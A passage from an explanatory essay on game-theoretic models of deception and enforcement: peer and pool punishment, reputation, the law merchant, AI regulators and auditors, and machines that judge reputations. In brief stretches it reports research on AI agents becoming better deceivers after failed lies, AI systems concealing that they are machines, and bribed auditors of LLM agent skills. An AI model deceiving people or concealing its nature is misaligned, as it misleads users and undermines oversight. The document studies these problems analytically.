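| Deceivers, interrogators and peer punishers | 20.3% | 59.9% | 20.2% |
| Deceivers and pool hybrids | 13.4% | 60.2% | 13.9% |
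| Deceivers and peer hybrids | 77.0% | 15.9% | 27.8% |

Deceivers destroy a system of punishment that works almost perfectly without them, and adding separate interrogators hardly helps. Only peer hybrids restore cooperation, and only under strong learning. Even then, peer hybrids, who investigate others, make up 74% of the society and plain cooperators just 3%. The share of hybrids also varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

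The formulas help explain this pattern. In a population of only peer punishers, nobody defects openly, so a lone deceiver loses nothing by deceiving and keeps the contribution. In a population of only interrogators, a lone open defector goes unpunished. Each kind of specialist can keep out one kind of free-rider but not the other, while peer hybrids keep out both. Among 99 peer hybrids, a deceiver loses 1.6 and an open defector loses 2.8, while each hybrid loses little more than the contribution of 1.

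Pool hybrids can also punish both kinds, but they pay for enforcement even when nobody is cheating. A plain cooperator among them pays the tax of 0.02 instead of about 0.75 for enforcement, which leaves it about 0.73 better off. Others copy the cooperator, enforcement disappears, and the free-riders return. Raising the penalty for deception helps only above 800, a thousand times its original value.

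This limits how far the comparison between peer and pool punishment generalizes. Sarkadi and colleagues built on a 2010 model by Karl Sigmund and others that also punished contributors who left enforcement to others, but replaced this second-order punishment with the small fixed tax. States can compel people to pay for auditors and regulators, so the failure of the pool hybrids is evidence only against a central body that people can choose to stop funding.

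### How fragile the success is

The peer hybrids' success also depends on a very small advantage over a lone plain cooperator. Before the usual scaling, one cooperator among 99 hybrids pays a tax of 0.5, and each hybrid pays 0.5 to interrogate it. The hybrids share the tax, which puts them ahead by 0.0002. With two plain cooperators, each hybrid has two agents to check, and the cooperators are ahead by about 0.02.

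If agents always copy whoever does better, the lone cooperator disappears and the hybrids are safe. The weaker learning in these simulations has a strength s of 1,000. Under the copying rule described in the first section, a lead of 0.02 then almost always decides who copies whom, but a lead of 0.0002 does so only slightly more often than chance. The lone cooperator therefore has about a 45% chance of gaining an imitator before it disappears. Cooperators then spread, fewer and fewer agents investigate, and deceivers can return.

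This probably explains much of the gap between 77% and 27.8%. If so, the result depends less on how quickly people learn in general than on the tax happening to equal the cost of one interrogation. A tax of 0.49 would put the lone cooperator ahead even under strong learning, while a tax of 0.6 would cut the cooperator's chance of gaining an imitator under weaker learning to about 1%. Sarkadi and colleagues find that a higher tax favours peer hybrids. Where nobody investigates deception, however, a higher tax promotes deceivers, because they do not pay it.

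### Skilled deceivers and better investigators

At the maximum skill of 1, both losses from deceiving are zero, so deceivers win however many interrogators there are. Deceiving is already the better strategy well below that level. A lone deceiver among 99 peer hybrids loses 3.2 × (1 − skill), which is less than a hybrid loses when the deceiver's skill is above about 0.68. A larger penalty can make up for a lower risk of getting caught, but not when that risk is zero.

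AI agents can improve with practice. In *Evolving Deception*, one model won 12% of its contests before learning from its own results and 56% afterwards, and it deceived more often as it improved. When a lie fails, agents of this kind try to tell a better lie instead of turning to honesty.

*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (Sarkadi, 2023) simulates a contest in which both deceivers and investigators can improve their theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. This reasoning has levels. A deceiver may think about what the victim believes, and an investigator may think about what the deceiver expects the victim to believe. In the simulations, investigators dominate deceivers only if they reason one level higher. Deceivers then gain by moving up a level, and investigators have to follow.

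Sarkadi (2024) used evolutionary simulations to ask whether societies of people and machines can withstand large-scale deception. According to *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026), this line of work shows that cooperation recovers only if agents consider the possibility of deception before they trust strangers. People tend to assume that others are telling the truth, and it takes mental effort not to.

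Too much suspicion also causes errors. Sarkadi and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which an extremely sceptical investigator drew a false conclusion from a truthful message. Their public goods games do not model this risk, because interrogators never punish an honest cooperator. If interrogators wrongly fined honest cooperators 10% of the time, the number of interrogators needed in the example above would rise from 44 to 54.

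The 2021 model also does not distinguish between people and machines. All agents have the same skill and costs, and learn in the same way. In a mixed society, machines might change the balance in either direction. Software that cut the cost of each check to a tenth would reduce the interrogator's total cost in the earlier example from 0.91 to 0.25. It would also protect the peer hybrids, since plain cooperators would do better than them only after reaching about a dozen in number, instead of two. But machines that raised deceivers' skill from 0.5 to 0.7 would defeat the hybrids altogether. We cannot tell from the model which of these changes is more likely.

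### Cycles of deception and vigilance

Investigators may not keep deception down for good, because their success removes the reason to investigate. Song and colleagues study this with a game from Sarkadi and Lewis's *The Triangles of Dishonesty* (2024), played by deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators. Truth-tellers and investigators are both honest, but only investigators check others, and they give up 0.25 to do so. A deceiver gains 0.5 by fooling a truth-teller, minus what it gives up to deceive. Payoffs measure relative advantage, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

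If deceiving reduces a player's payoff by 0.4, a deceiver gains 0.1 against a truth-teller, a truth-teller gains 0.25 against an investigator, and an investigator gains 0.15 against a deceiver. Each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. Investigators spread when deceivers are common. Truth-tellers then replace the investigators, because checking lowers the investigators' payoff, and deceivers spread again by exploiting the truth-tellers.

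The cycle occurs only when the cost of deceiving is between 0.25 and 0.5. Deceivers beat both other strategies if deceiving costs less than investigating, and truth-tellers do if deceiving costs more than 0.5. Song and colleagues found cycles at a cost of 0.4 whether 900 agents all interacted with one another, only with neighbours on a grid, or through a network in which a few agents had many connections.

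They also report that a penalty for exposed deceivers does not stop the cycles and moves the population towards deceivers and investigators. This is weak evidence against punishment, because the game's penalty reduces a deceiver's loss from exposure when deceiving costs more than investigating. A deceiver who meets an investigator receives (0.25 − 0.4) × (1 − ε), where ε is the size of the penalty, so the deceiver loses 0.15 when ε is zero but only 0.03 when ε is 0.8.

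Other models also produce cycles. Physics Today's *The cost and benefit of deception* (2015) describes simulations by Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc with up to 36 million players on a grid. Conditional cooperators refuse to cooperate with any defector they detect, while deceptive defectors give up part of their payoff to avoid detection altogether. In one run, cooperators gained ground on open defectors and then lost ground to deceptive ones. Increasing the payoff that deceivers had to give up sometimes made deception more successful, and making detection more likely did not always increase cooperation. When three strategies keep one another in check, a measure that weakens one of them can also weaken its rivals.

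Some deceivers may not respond to penalties at all. Song and colleagues report that, in the game by Sarkadi and Lewis, deception is stable only when agents want to do better than others, not when they care just about their own payoff. An agent that will accept a loss to inflict a larger one on a competitor is hard to deter with fines. This matters for markets, where a seller may be paid for its rank rather than its profit.

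### Catching more cheats or punishing them harder

Under the first section's condition, if a liar has no standing to lose, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of discovery. Cremene, Dumitrescu and Cremene (2014), in *A Strategic Interaction Model of Punishment Favoring Contagion of Honest Behavior*, find that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity. In their Social Honesty game, players on a grid deal honestly or dishonestly with their eight neighbours. Two honest players both gain. If only one is dishonest, the honest player gets nothing and the dishonest one gains 3, unless punished. After each round, players copy whichever neighbour did best.

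In one experiment, half of the players were honest at the start. Their share fell to about 2% within three rounds, because dishonest players could exploit so many honest ones. A few small clusters of honest players, who dealt mostly with one another, survived and grew. After 300 rounds about 60% of the population was honest, and the share stayed near that level for 100,000 rounds. In further experiments, having clusters at the start mattered more than the number of honest players.

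Making punishment more severe had little effect when it was very unlikely. Once punishment was more likely, mild penalties could be as effective as harsh ones. This is partly due to the game's rules, because a punished player loses the gain from cheating as well as incurring the penalty. If the chance of punishment is 20% and the penalty is 2, cheating an honest neighbour brings an average of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2. Doubling the penalty lowers this to 1.6, while doubling the chance lowers it to 1.

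Copying probably increases the difference. If the chance of punishment is 5% per encounter, about two thirds of dishonest players get through all eight encounters in a round without a penalty. Their neighbours see them succeed and copy them, however harsh the penalty is for those who are punished. At 30%, only about 6% escape punishment for the whole round. When agents learn by copying, deterrence therefore depends on how many cheats visibly prosper, whereas an agent that calculates the average payoff would also respond to a rare but severe fine.

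Cheats who protect one another are harder to deter. Cremene and colleagues ran a version in which dishonest players risked punishment only when they cheated an honest player. At one level of severity, the chance of punishment had to be twice as high as before for honest players to prevail. It also had to be much higher when the gain from cheating doubled.

### Investigation with a memory

Sarkadi and colleagues' public goods games do not track reputation. A deceiver whom an interrogator exposes incurs the penalty but can pass for a cooperator again in the next game, and other agents learn nothing from the exposure. Interrogators also keep giving up payoff to check cooperators who have passed every earlier check. The games therefore show only how investigation performs without reputation, not how the two compare.

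A shared record would probably reduce the number of interrogators needed. Exposing one fraud would warn everyone, and the deceiver would lose good standing as well as pay the fine. In the first section's example, a fine of just over 2 was enough to deter a lie because the liar would also lose good standing. If good standing were worth nothing, the fine would have to be 20.

The best real-world example that Sarkadi and colleagues give is Silk Road, an illegal online drug market that combined investigation with a record. Users could check its forums to see how sellers had described their goods and whether those descriptions had proved true. Members also received rewards for exposing bad sellers, and the researchers see these members as a real counterpart to peer hybrids. But each discovery helped later buyers because the forums preserved it, and the model leaves out this kind of record.

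Volunteers may also fail to turn up. Sarkadi and colleagues mention WikiTribune, a news site started by Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, where volunteers were meant to check facts alongside professional journalists. Wales said problems with the site's design had kept a community from flourishing, and he replaced the site with a social network. One likely reason for such failures is that checking benefits others more than the person who does it, a problem that Silk Road's rewards addressed.

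### When punishment costs more than it saves

A society can become more cooperative and still end up worse off, because punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, measure welfare as the population's total payoff minus any spending by an outside institution. In their game, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get nothing, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1.

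The total payoff is therefore 2 when both cooperate and 1 when only one does. If a cooperator then gives up 1 to take 3 from the defector, the total falls from 1 to −3. Each later encounter in which a former defector cooperates with a cooperator adds only 1 to the total, so the punishment has to bring about four such encounters to make up for the loss.

In their simulations, peer punishment usually led to more cooperation than peer reward, in which players give up some of their own payoff to raise a cooperator's. But reward led to higher welfare in most cases. Welfare usually fell as punishment took more from defectors for each unit of payoff that punishers gave up, even though this tends to increase cooperation.

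Han and colleagues also considered an institution that pays for rewards or punishments. Equally efficient rewards and punishments produced the same amount of cooperation, but punishment raised welfare above zero only if each unit of spending took more than 2 units from defectors. Full cooperation did not always maximize welfare. When each unit of spending took 3 units from defectors, welfare peaked at a penalty of about 1.6, with roughly 80% of players cooperating. A harsher penalty raised cooperation but lowered welfare.

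This objection applies most strongly to penalties that destroy value. In the model, nobody receives what the defector loses. A fine paid to the victim transfers money rather than destroying it, so the cost to society is what people spend on investigating the deception and collecting the fine. When deception is possible, a deceiver who passes for a cooperator can also collect rewards. The model has no deceivers, so its comparison probably makes rewards look better than they would be in markets where honesty is hard to verify.

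Lying can also do enough damage to justify considerable spending to prevent it. In Lei and colleagues' market, each counterfeit sale costs the buyer 6 dollars more than it gains the seller. When 13% of sales are counterfeit, the loss averages about 77 cents per sale. Inspecting every item to prevent this loss would be worthwhile only if each inspection cost less than that. With a forfeit of 8 dollars, inspecting just over a quarter of items would make each lie unprofitable, at least on the single-item calculation in the first section. Each inspection could then cost up to about 3 dollars, if sellers respond to the threat.

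## The case for institutional rules

Someone has to carry out and pay for such inspections, and traders need a reason to believe the inspector. Supporters of institutional rules argue that reputation and punishment work only once rules settle who keeps the records, who checks them, who is liable for a lie and who pays. A well-known model of how such rules can work comes from medieval trade.

### A judge who sells information

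Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, ask how merchants at the Champagne fairs could trust one another. The fairs were the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries, and merchants there often promised to deliver or pay later. In their account, judges settled disputes under a commercial code called the law merchant but could not seize the goods of a merchant who had already gone home, so it is not obvious why anyone obeyed them.

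In the model, two honest traders each gain 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains α, which is more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, neither gains anything, just as if they had not traded. No two traders meet twice and nobody sees other people's trades, so without an institution everyone cheats.

Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge who keeps a list of merchants with unpaid damages. Each trade now has five steps:

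1. Each merchant may pay Q to ask the judge whether the partner is on the list.
2. The two merchants trade, honestly or not.
3. A cheated merchant may complain to the judge at a cost of C, but only if he made the enquiry in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. If he refuses, the judge puts him on the list.

Merchants refuse to trade with anyone on the list and with anyone who skipped the enquiry. Let D be what paying the damages costs the cheat, and let d be the weight of the next trade relative to today's. Honest trade is then an equilibrium, meaning that no merchant gains by departing from it alone, if

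α − 1 ≤ D ≤ (1 − Q) × d/(1 − d)

and the victim receives at least C. The damages have to cancel the gain from cheating, but the cheat must still prefer paying them to losing all future trade. And unless the damages cover the cost of complaining, no victim will complain.

Suppose that cheating brings 7 instead of 1, an enquiry costs 1/3, a complaint costs 3 and d is 0.9. Suppose also that half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim, because merchants live far apart and own things that are hard to sell. Damages that cost the cheat 6 cancel his gain and leave the victim with 3, just enough to make complaining worthwhile. Future trade is worth 2/3 × 9 = 6 to the cheat, so he is just willing to pay, and honesty survives even though cheating brings seven times as much.

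The first section's condition for honesty adds the fine F to the value of the cheat's lost standing. Here the fine is voluntary. A cheat pays it only to keep his standing, so it can never exceed what that standing is worth to him. If he pays, he can go on trading.

Merchants also have a selfish reason to check one another, which the interrogators of the previous section lacked. A merchant who skips the enquiry loses the right to complain, so his partner has no reason to deal honestly with him. The enquiry fees can pay the judge even when there are no disputes. Since nobody cheats in equilibrium, the system costs each merchant only Q per trade.

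Traders in the model can only choose "honest" or "cheat", and they make no statements. But cheating means breaking a promise about goods or payment, so the result is more directly relevant to honesty than results from the donation game.

### When the judge takes bribes

A judge who controls the list can demand money from an honest merchant by threatening to put him on it. Milgrom and colleagues show that merchants can resist if they expect that anyone who pays once will face further demands. A threatened merchant then refuses, misses one trade and comes back for the next, while the judge loses a fee and gains nothing from the threat.

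This defence works only if the temptation to cheat is somewhat smaller than before. In the example above, a merchant who refuses to pay a bribe keeps future trade worth 6. If he pays a bribe B, cheats his partner and never returns, he gets 7 − 1/3 − B, which is more than 6 for any bribe below about 0.67. If cheating brought 6 instead of 7, he would refuse to pay even a tiny bribe.

A merchant who owes damages can bribe the judge to hide the debt. The merchant can then cheat the next partner, refuse to pay again and share the proceeds of up to 6.67 with the judge. Milgrom and colleagues think this is the hardest form of corruption to deter, and they leave it unsolved.

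*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) describes a system in which auditors vote on whether add-on skills for LLM agents are malicious, and an auditor who votes falsely forfeits a stake. Truthful voting is the only stable strategy in the paper's game, and in a simulation over many rounds, auditors who often voted falsely lost both their stakes and their reputations. But the game assumes that any bribe for a false vote is smaller than the reward for an honest one. A developer who expects to make a lot of money from a malicious skill could offer far more.

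Historians dispute the medieval evidence. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, by Edwards and Ogilvie, finds that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* mentions research that casts doubt on whether the law merchant existed as a legal code. The model's logic doesn't depend on the history, but the claim that merchants once managed without a state does. Milgrom and colleagues themselves write that the fairs jailed merchants caught cheating there.

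They also explain that states eventually took over because a state that can seize a cheat's property does not need every trader to pay for an enquiry before every deal. They admit that their model covers only one trading centre, so it cannot explain how news of a cheat reached the next town. Online sellers who move to another platform pose the same problem today.

### Users, developers and regulators

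Judges and regulators need a reason to do their jobs properly. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model this as a game between users, AI developers and regulators. Users decide whether to trust and adopt a product, developers whether to follow the safety rules, and regulators whether to enforce them. Members of each group copy whichever of their peers do best. The game is about compliance and contains no false claims, although a developer does profit from deception when its users wrongly believe that its product is safe.

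The table gives the payoffs when the user adopts the product. It uses the researchers' main numbers, with −0.4 as an example of what an unsafe product is worth to its user.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

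If the user stays away, nobody earns anything, but a safe developer still loses the 0.5 that safety costs and an enforcing regulator loses the 0.5 that enforcement costs.

A developer who complies always spends 0.5 on safety, and avoids a fine of 1.5 only if the user adopts and the regulator enforces. Developers therefore gain by complying when the share of users who adopt, multiplied by the share of regulators who enforce, exceeds one third. If 80% of users adopt, at least 42% of regulators have to enforce.

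But regulators do better by not enforcing, whatever the others do. Once they stop, developers stop complying. Users then leave if unsafe products harm them, or stay if the products are still of some use. Nobody imposes fines, so q is zero in the condition for honesty and a heavier fine F changes nothing.

One remedy is for the government to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. If each catch brings a regulator 1.5 more than the punishment costs it, and all users adopt, enforcement is profitable only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. When regulators enforce, developers comply, and soon there is hardly anyone to catch. The regulators then stop, and the unsafe developers come back. Alalawi and colleagues find that this cycle can continue indefinitely.

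Raising the fine does not end the cycle. With these numbers, the cycle moves around a point where a third of regulators enforce and a third of developers are unsafe. If the fine doubles to 3, the share of enforcing regulators at that point falls to a sixth, while the share of unsafe developers stays at a third. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". A heavier fine deters developers with less enforcement, so regulators enforce less. The share of developers who comply depends on the regulators' own payoffs.

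The other remedy relies on users who know each regulator's record and adopt a product only if a good regulator oversees it. A regulator that stopped enforcing would then save 0.5 but lose its income of 4, so it keeps enforcing even when every developer complies. Developers earn 3.5 if they comply and 2.5 if they don't. Nobody gains by changing course, so the cycle ends. This works because the regulator has a reputation to lose, so users must be able to tell good regulators from bad ones.

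Regulation fails if enforcement is too expensive. If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, a regulator loses 1 by enforcing even with full adoption and all developers complying. Discerning users may then go without products that would have been useful to them despite being unsafe. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for the most advanced AI, because evaluators compete with developers for the same computers and experts.

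The model assumes that regulators' records are public and accurate. To make them so, Alalawi and colleagues suggest registering AI models, so that users can match an evaluation to a system, and having regulators announce their tests in advance. Users also have to keep paying attention. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models trust as checking less often, and finds that when users trust companies completely, the companies can shift more and more risk onto them.

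### How to pay an auditor

Governments may leave the checking to private auditors. An auditor who takes the money without checking properly is a deceiver like those in the previous section. In *Both eyes open* (2023; final version 2024), Bova, Di Stefano and Han ask what kind of payment prevents this.

In the model, a good auditor spends 1 unit more than a bad one and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a bad auditor catches none. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to behave safely. In the case that matters most, companies behave safely only under a good auditor.

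Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Under a good auditor, companies act safely, so the auditor catches nobody and loses the 1 it invested. A bad auditor also catches nobody but spends nothing. Auditors therefore stop investing, and companies stay unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't help, because an auditor who deters every offence never collects it.

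Bova and colleagues propose paying every auditor 1.2 in advance and taking the money back if the government discovers an unsafe company that the auditor missed. A good auditor keeps the payment and ends up with 0.2, while a bad one loses it and ends up with nothing. The payment works because it rewards auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for detecting it.

This remedy requires another inspector behind the auditor, because the government has to find out about the missed companies somehow. Also, if companies become safe whatever their auditor does, a bad auditor keeps 1.2 while a good one keeps only 0.2. Auditors then get lazy and unsafe companies return, which is one reason the simulations never end with only good auditors. When the risks are low, auditing that is too strict slows down companies that society would rather see move fast. In the main setting, a detection rate of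 about 60% strikes the best balance.

Most real arrangements are further from this ideal. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the audited company pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that organisations assessing AI rely on philanthropy and payments from AI companies, and warns that auditors can favour their clients without meaning to. It suggests that insurers might pay instead, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk, or that an industry-wide levy could fund the work. It recommends none of these funding models yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

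An auditor can also be financially independent without being independent in its judgment. *Who Audits Whom* points out that an AI auditor built on the same underlying model as the system it checks is likely to share its blind spots. If each misses a given fault 10% of the time, both miss it 1% of the time when their mistakes are uncorrelated and 5.5% of the time when the correlation is 0.5.

### LLM agents in the regulation game

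If organisations use LLM agents to help draft or test rules, it matters how those agents treat regulation. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the game between users, developers and regulators. In each game, one model played all three roles, and the agents could not talk to one another. Games lasted either one round or ten.

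In the one-round games, making users' trust depend on the regulator's record had opposite effects on the two models. GPT-4o's users mostly refused to trust when they knew nothing about the regulators. With that information, its agents became more trusting and more compliant, even at an enforcement cost of 5, where the theory predicts failure. Mistral Large's agents mostly trusted and complied without the information, but with it they tended to end up with no adoption, no safety and no enforcement, even at a cost of 0.5, where the theory predicts success.

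Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while those played by Mistral Large cooperated less for a while and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues also gave individual agents personalities, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator. Both models then mostly settled on distrust and defection, although the payoffs favoured trust.

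This is weak evidence against the theory, because two models, both now old, produced opposite results with the same payoffs. It is better evidence against relying on LLM agents to test a regulation. A ministry testing conditional trust would have adopted it after using GPT-4o but dropped it after using Mistral Large.

### Communities that write their own rules

*Self-governing systems* (Pitt, Mertzani and Ober, 2025) describes groups of people and artificial agents that make, apply and change their own rules without any external authority. One example is a shared office where software controls the lights and heating. A program designed to save energy would turn everything off, while the people want heat and light. The group needs agreed rules for settling such conflicts and a way to revise those rules.

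Pitt and colleagues list eight things the rules of such a group should settle. These include who may join, who keeps the group's shared knowledge, how members change the rules, and how the group monitors compliance and punishes violations. Members must be able to appeal a punishment. Their consent must be informed, meaningful and revocable, so anyone can leave.

If Milgrom and colleagues are right, the medieval merchants were close to this. Members of a group often know better than an outside regulator what counts as a lie among them. A buyer of second-hand books, for instance, knows that "good condition" allows for a cracked spine. But the proposal is a set of design principles, with no model or experiment to show that the groups would stay honest.

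The right to leave makes honesty harder to sustain, for the same reason that sellers about to exit a market are hard to deter. The group can ask for a deposit on entry, or make membership valuable enough that few want to give it up.

Pitt and colleagues note that automatically terminating members who break the rules would not affect an AI as it would a person. They also warn that an artificial member may act for outsiders, such as the company that supplies the office software. Expelling the program then does little unless the company loses something too. They also take seriously the old worry that any organisation, however democratic at the start, ends up controlled by a few people who run it for themselves.

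### Rules already on the books

Legislators have already changed several terms of the condition for honesty, g ≤ q × (dv/(1 − d) + F).

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with a machine, unless it is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and breaking it can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rule raises F for one lie, a machine posing as a human. It also makes the provider liable rather than the program. But it does little to stop a chatbot that has disclosed it is a machine from making other false claims, such as misdescribing a used car.

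Since October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews has prohibited businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or who never used the product, including reviews written by AI. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. These penalties raise F for the reviewer, but for the seller the rule mainly protects v. A seller that could buy enough fake praise to restore its good name after a year would lose only 1.8, instead of the 18 in the first section's example.

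Illinois has adopted an audit requirement for large AI developers. Audits are meant to raise q, the chance that others discover a false claim about safety. If Bova and colleagues are right, how much audits raise q will depend on what an auditor stands to lose by missing a false claim.

### When scoring becomes control

A record that deters lying very well also gives great power to whoever keeps it. With standing worth 2 a year and a gain from lying of 10, the liar in the first section is deterred only if the chance of discovery exceeds 56%. If a government replaced separate records with a single score that also decided who gets a loan, a flat or a train ticket, good standing might be worth 10 a year. A liar who lost it for ever would then lose 90 instead of 18, and a discovery rate of just over 11% would be enough to deter lying. Such a score is tempting because it would keep people honest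 even if most lies went undiscovered.

But an honest person would also lose 90 instead of 18 from a false verdict, and an official could extort far more by threatening to enter one. The merchants in the law merchant model could resist extortion by skipping a trade, but nobody can opt out of a score that governs housing and travel. Pitt and colleagues recall a warning by Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, that a group of people could use governing machines to increase their control over everyone else.

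Scores also distort what they measure. Pitt and colleagues observe that organisations can focus so much on their metrics that they neglect substance. An official honesty score would probably count what is easy to record, such as late payments, and miss a well-told lie. The people in charge of it could also use it to punish conduct that has nothing to do with honesty.

Defenders of official records reply that the law can limit what a score is used for. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some social scoring, namely the use of AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. A marketplace can still show buyers that a seller has misdescribed goods, but a landlord may not use such a score to turn the seller away.

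The ban in effect caps v. It keeps the loss in the example near 18, so a society that accepts the limit has to rely more on discovery and fines. That trade-off seems reasonable, because a wrongly imposed fine is much easier to make up for than years without a home.

The right to appeal deals with errors inside the permitted scope. It does little good if the appeal goes back to whoever issued the score, since a judge who had sold a false entry would be unlikely to overturn it. An independent appeal makes false entries less useful for extortion, though it takes time and will sometimes clear a liar.

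The ban protects only human beings. A platform may still give a software agent a single score that applies everywhere, and the case against this is weaker because the agent does not need housing or transport. But many agents act for one person, and a bad score for the agent could shut its owner out of the housing and transport markets.

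## The case for building honest machines into the population

Reputation, punishment and rules are meant to give agents that could be dishonest an incentive to be honest. A machine's designer can also fix its conduct in advance. A program that always refuses to deal with known cheats needs no incentive to keep refusing. Advocates argue that enough such machines would change the incentives for everyone else.

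Shopping agents that never buy from sellers with a record of false descriptions, for example, could make good standing more valuable. The liar in the first section gained 10 and expected to lose 9, with good standing worth 2 a year. If business from these agents raised that value to 2.3, the expected loss would rise to 10.35, and the seller would do better by being honest.

Machines with fixed behaviour can influence people by treating them according to their past conduct, or by setting an example that people copy. Researchers have modelled both, but mostly to study helping, punishing and fair division. The machines in these models make no statements that could be false, except in one model where a machine may hide that it is a machine.

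### One consistent judge among people who disagree

Pires and Santos added a machine to a population of 100 players who represent people. Everyone plays the donation game under private assessment. These players always help, never help, or discriminate by helping only those they consider good, and they copy strategies that do better. The machine follows one of the same three strategies and never changes it.

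In each encounter, a player meets the machine with probability τ and another player otherwise. The machine could also be thousands of copies of one program, such as a popular chatbot, if they all share one set of opinions. The copies would then never disagree with one another, but they would all share any mistake one of them made about somebody.

Players judge one another using one of the four assessment rules described earlier. They judge the machine by its actions alone, so it looks good when it helps and bad when it refuses, whoever the recipient is. Pires and Santos base this assumption on experiments in which people judged other people mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by what they did. Players also never copy the machine, so it can influence them only through payoffs and reputations.

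A discriminating machine raises cooperation under all four rules, including the three under which private disagreements had kept cooperation close to zero. Under image scoring and simple standing, a small share of encounters with the machine is enough to raise it. Under shunning and stern judging, cooperation barely rises until τ passes a threshold, and then almost everyone cooperates.

A more generous machine that always helps does worse. It reduces cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, and usually leaves it at zero under the other two rules. A machine that never helps reduces cooperation in most cases.

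### Why a discriminating machine works

The model's payoffs explain these results. Let x be the share of players who discriminate. Let G be how much likelier a discriminating player is to think well of a helper than of a refuser, and let M be the same difference for the machine. Always helping then does better than never helping when

b × (τM + (1 − τ)xG) > c.

Suppose that b = 3, c = 1 and the machine tells helpers from refusers perfectly, so M = 1. If τ is 0.4, the machine's help is worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 more to a helper than to a refuser. A helper gives up only 1, so helping is worthwhile even if no player discriminates. If τ is 0.2, the machine's help contributes 0.6 and discriminating players must supply the other 0.4. They can if they make up just over a sixth of the population and judge perfectly. Without the machine, they would have to make up more than a third.

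A machine that always helps treats helpers and refusers the same, so the first term is zero. It also replaces encounters in which other players might have rewarded helpers. If half of all encounters are with such a machine, the required share of discriminators who judge perfectly rises from a third to two thirds.

Under private assessment, G is close to zero because players who disagree about everyone can hardly tell helpers from refusers. The machine can tell them apart better because it judges people from its own encounters, and it has many more encounters than any one player.

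The model also gives the threshold under the stricter rules. Under shunning, anyone who helps a bad recipient gets a bad name. If there are no errors, a lone helper in a society of refusers can therefore earn a good name with the machine only by helping the machine itself, which happens in a share τ of encounters. M then equals τ, and helping is worthwhile when τ² exceeds c/b. With the same costs and benefits, τ must be above 0.58, compared with 0.33 under image scoring. Once a few players help, there are more good recipients, so a good name becomes easier to earn and cooperation spreads quickly. The same calculation for stern judging gives a threshold of two thirds.

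The machine's success depends on whether helpers and refusers end up with different reputations, which does not always require more agreement among players. Adding the machine reduces disagreement under simple standing and stern judging but increases it under shunning. Without the machine, players under shunning mostly agree because they think badly of almost everyone.

Pires and Santos also had players judge the machine by the same rule they used for one another. This increased cooperation under simple standing, which excuses justified refusals, and reduced it under shunning. Under stern judging, cooperation began to rise sharply at a lower benefit, but players' opinions no longer distinguished those who helped from those who refused. People's tendency to judge machines only by their actions could therefore help or hinder cooperation, depending on how people judge one another.

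Pires and Santos use "humans" as shorthand for players that adapt by copying, and no human subjects took part. Their result concerns cooperation rather than truth-telling. It still gives good reason to think a machine should reward good conduct selectively, because that conclusion depends only on the payoffs above and not on any particular view of human psychology.

### When people stop judging for themselves

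If players meet a discriminating machine often enough, most of them stop discriminating and help everybody. The machine already withholds help from refusers, so players have less reason to do it themselves. Pires and Santos describe this as delegating the judging to the machine. In their example, which uses simple standing and sets b at three times c, a population of refusers turns into one where most players always help and a minority discriminate.

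This saves people trouble, but it makes cooperation depend on whoever runs the machine. Suppose τ is 0.4 and the operator replaces the discriminating machine with one that helps everyone. A player who refuses to help now saves 1 and loses almost nothing, because few players check reputations. Defectors can then spread, as in Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations.

A mistaken or biased machine would be dangerous for the same reason. When many people judge separately, someone with an undeserved bad reputation can still get help from those who disagree. If one machine does nearly all the judging, it can shut that person out of 40% of encounters at once. Pires and Santos stress that they do not endorse algorithmic discrimination, and that reputations in their model reflect only whether someone cooperates.

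### Bargaining with a machine that may hide what it is

Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, study machines meant to make people fairer. Their main model uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of 1 and a second player accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Each player has an offer p, the share it proposes to give away, and a demand q, the smallest share it will accept.

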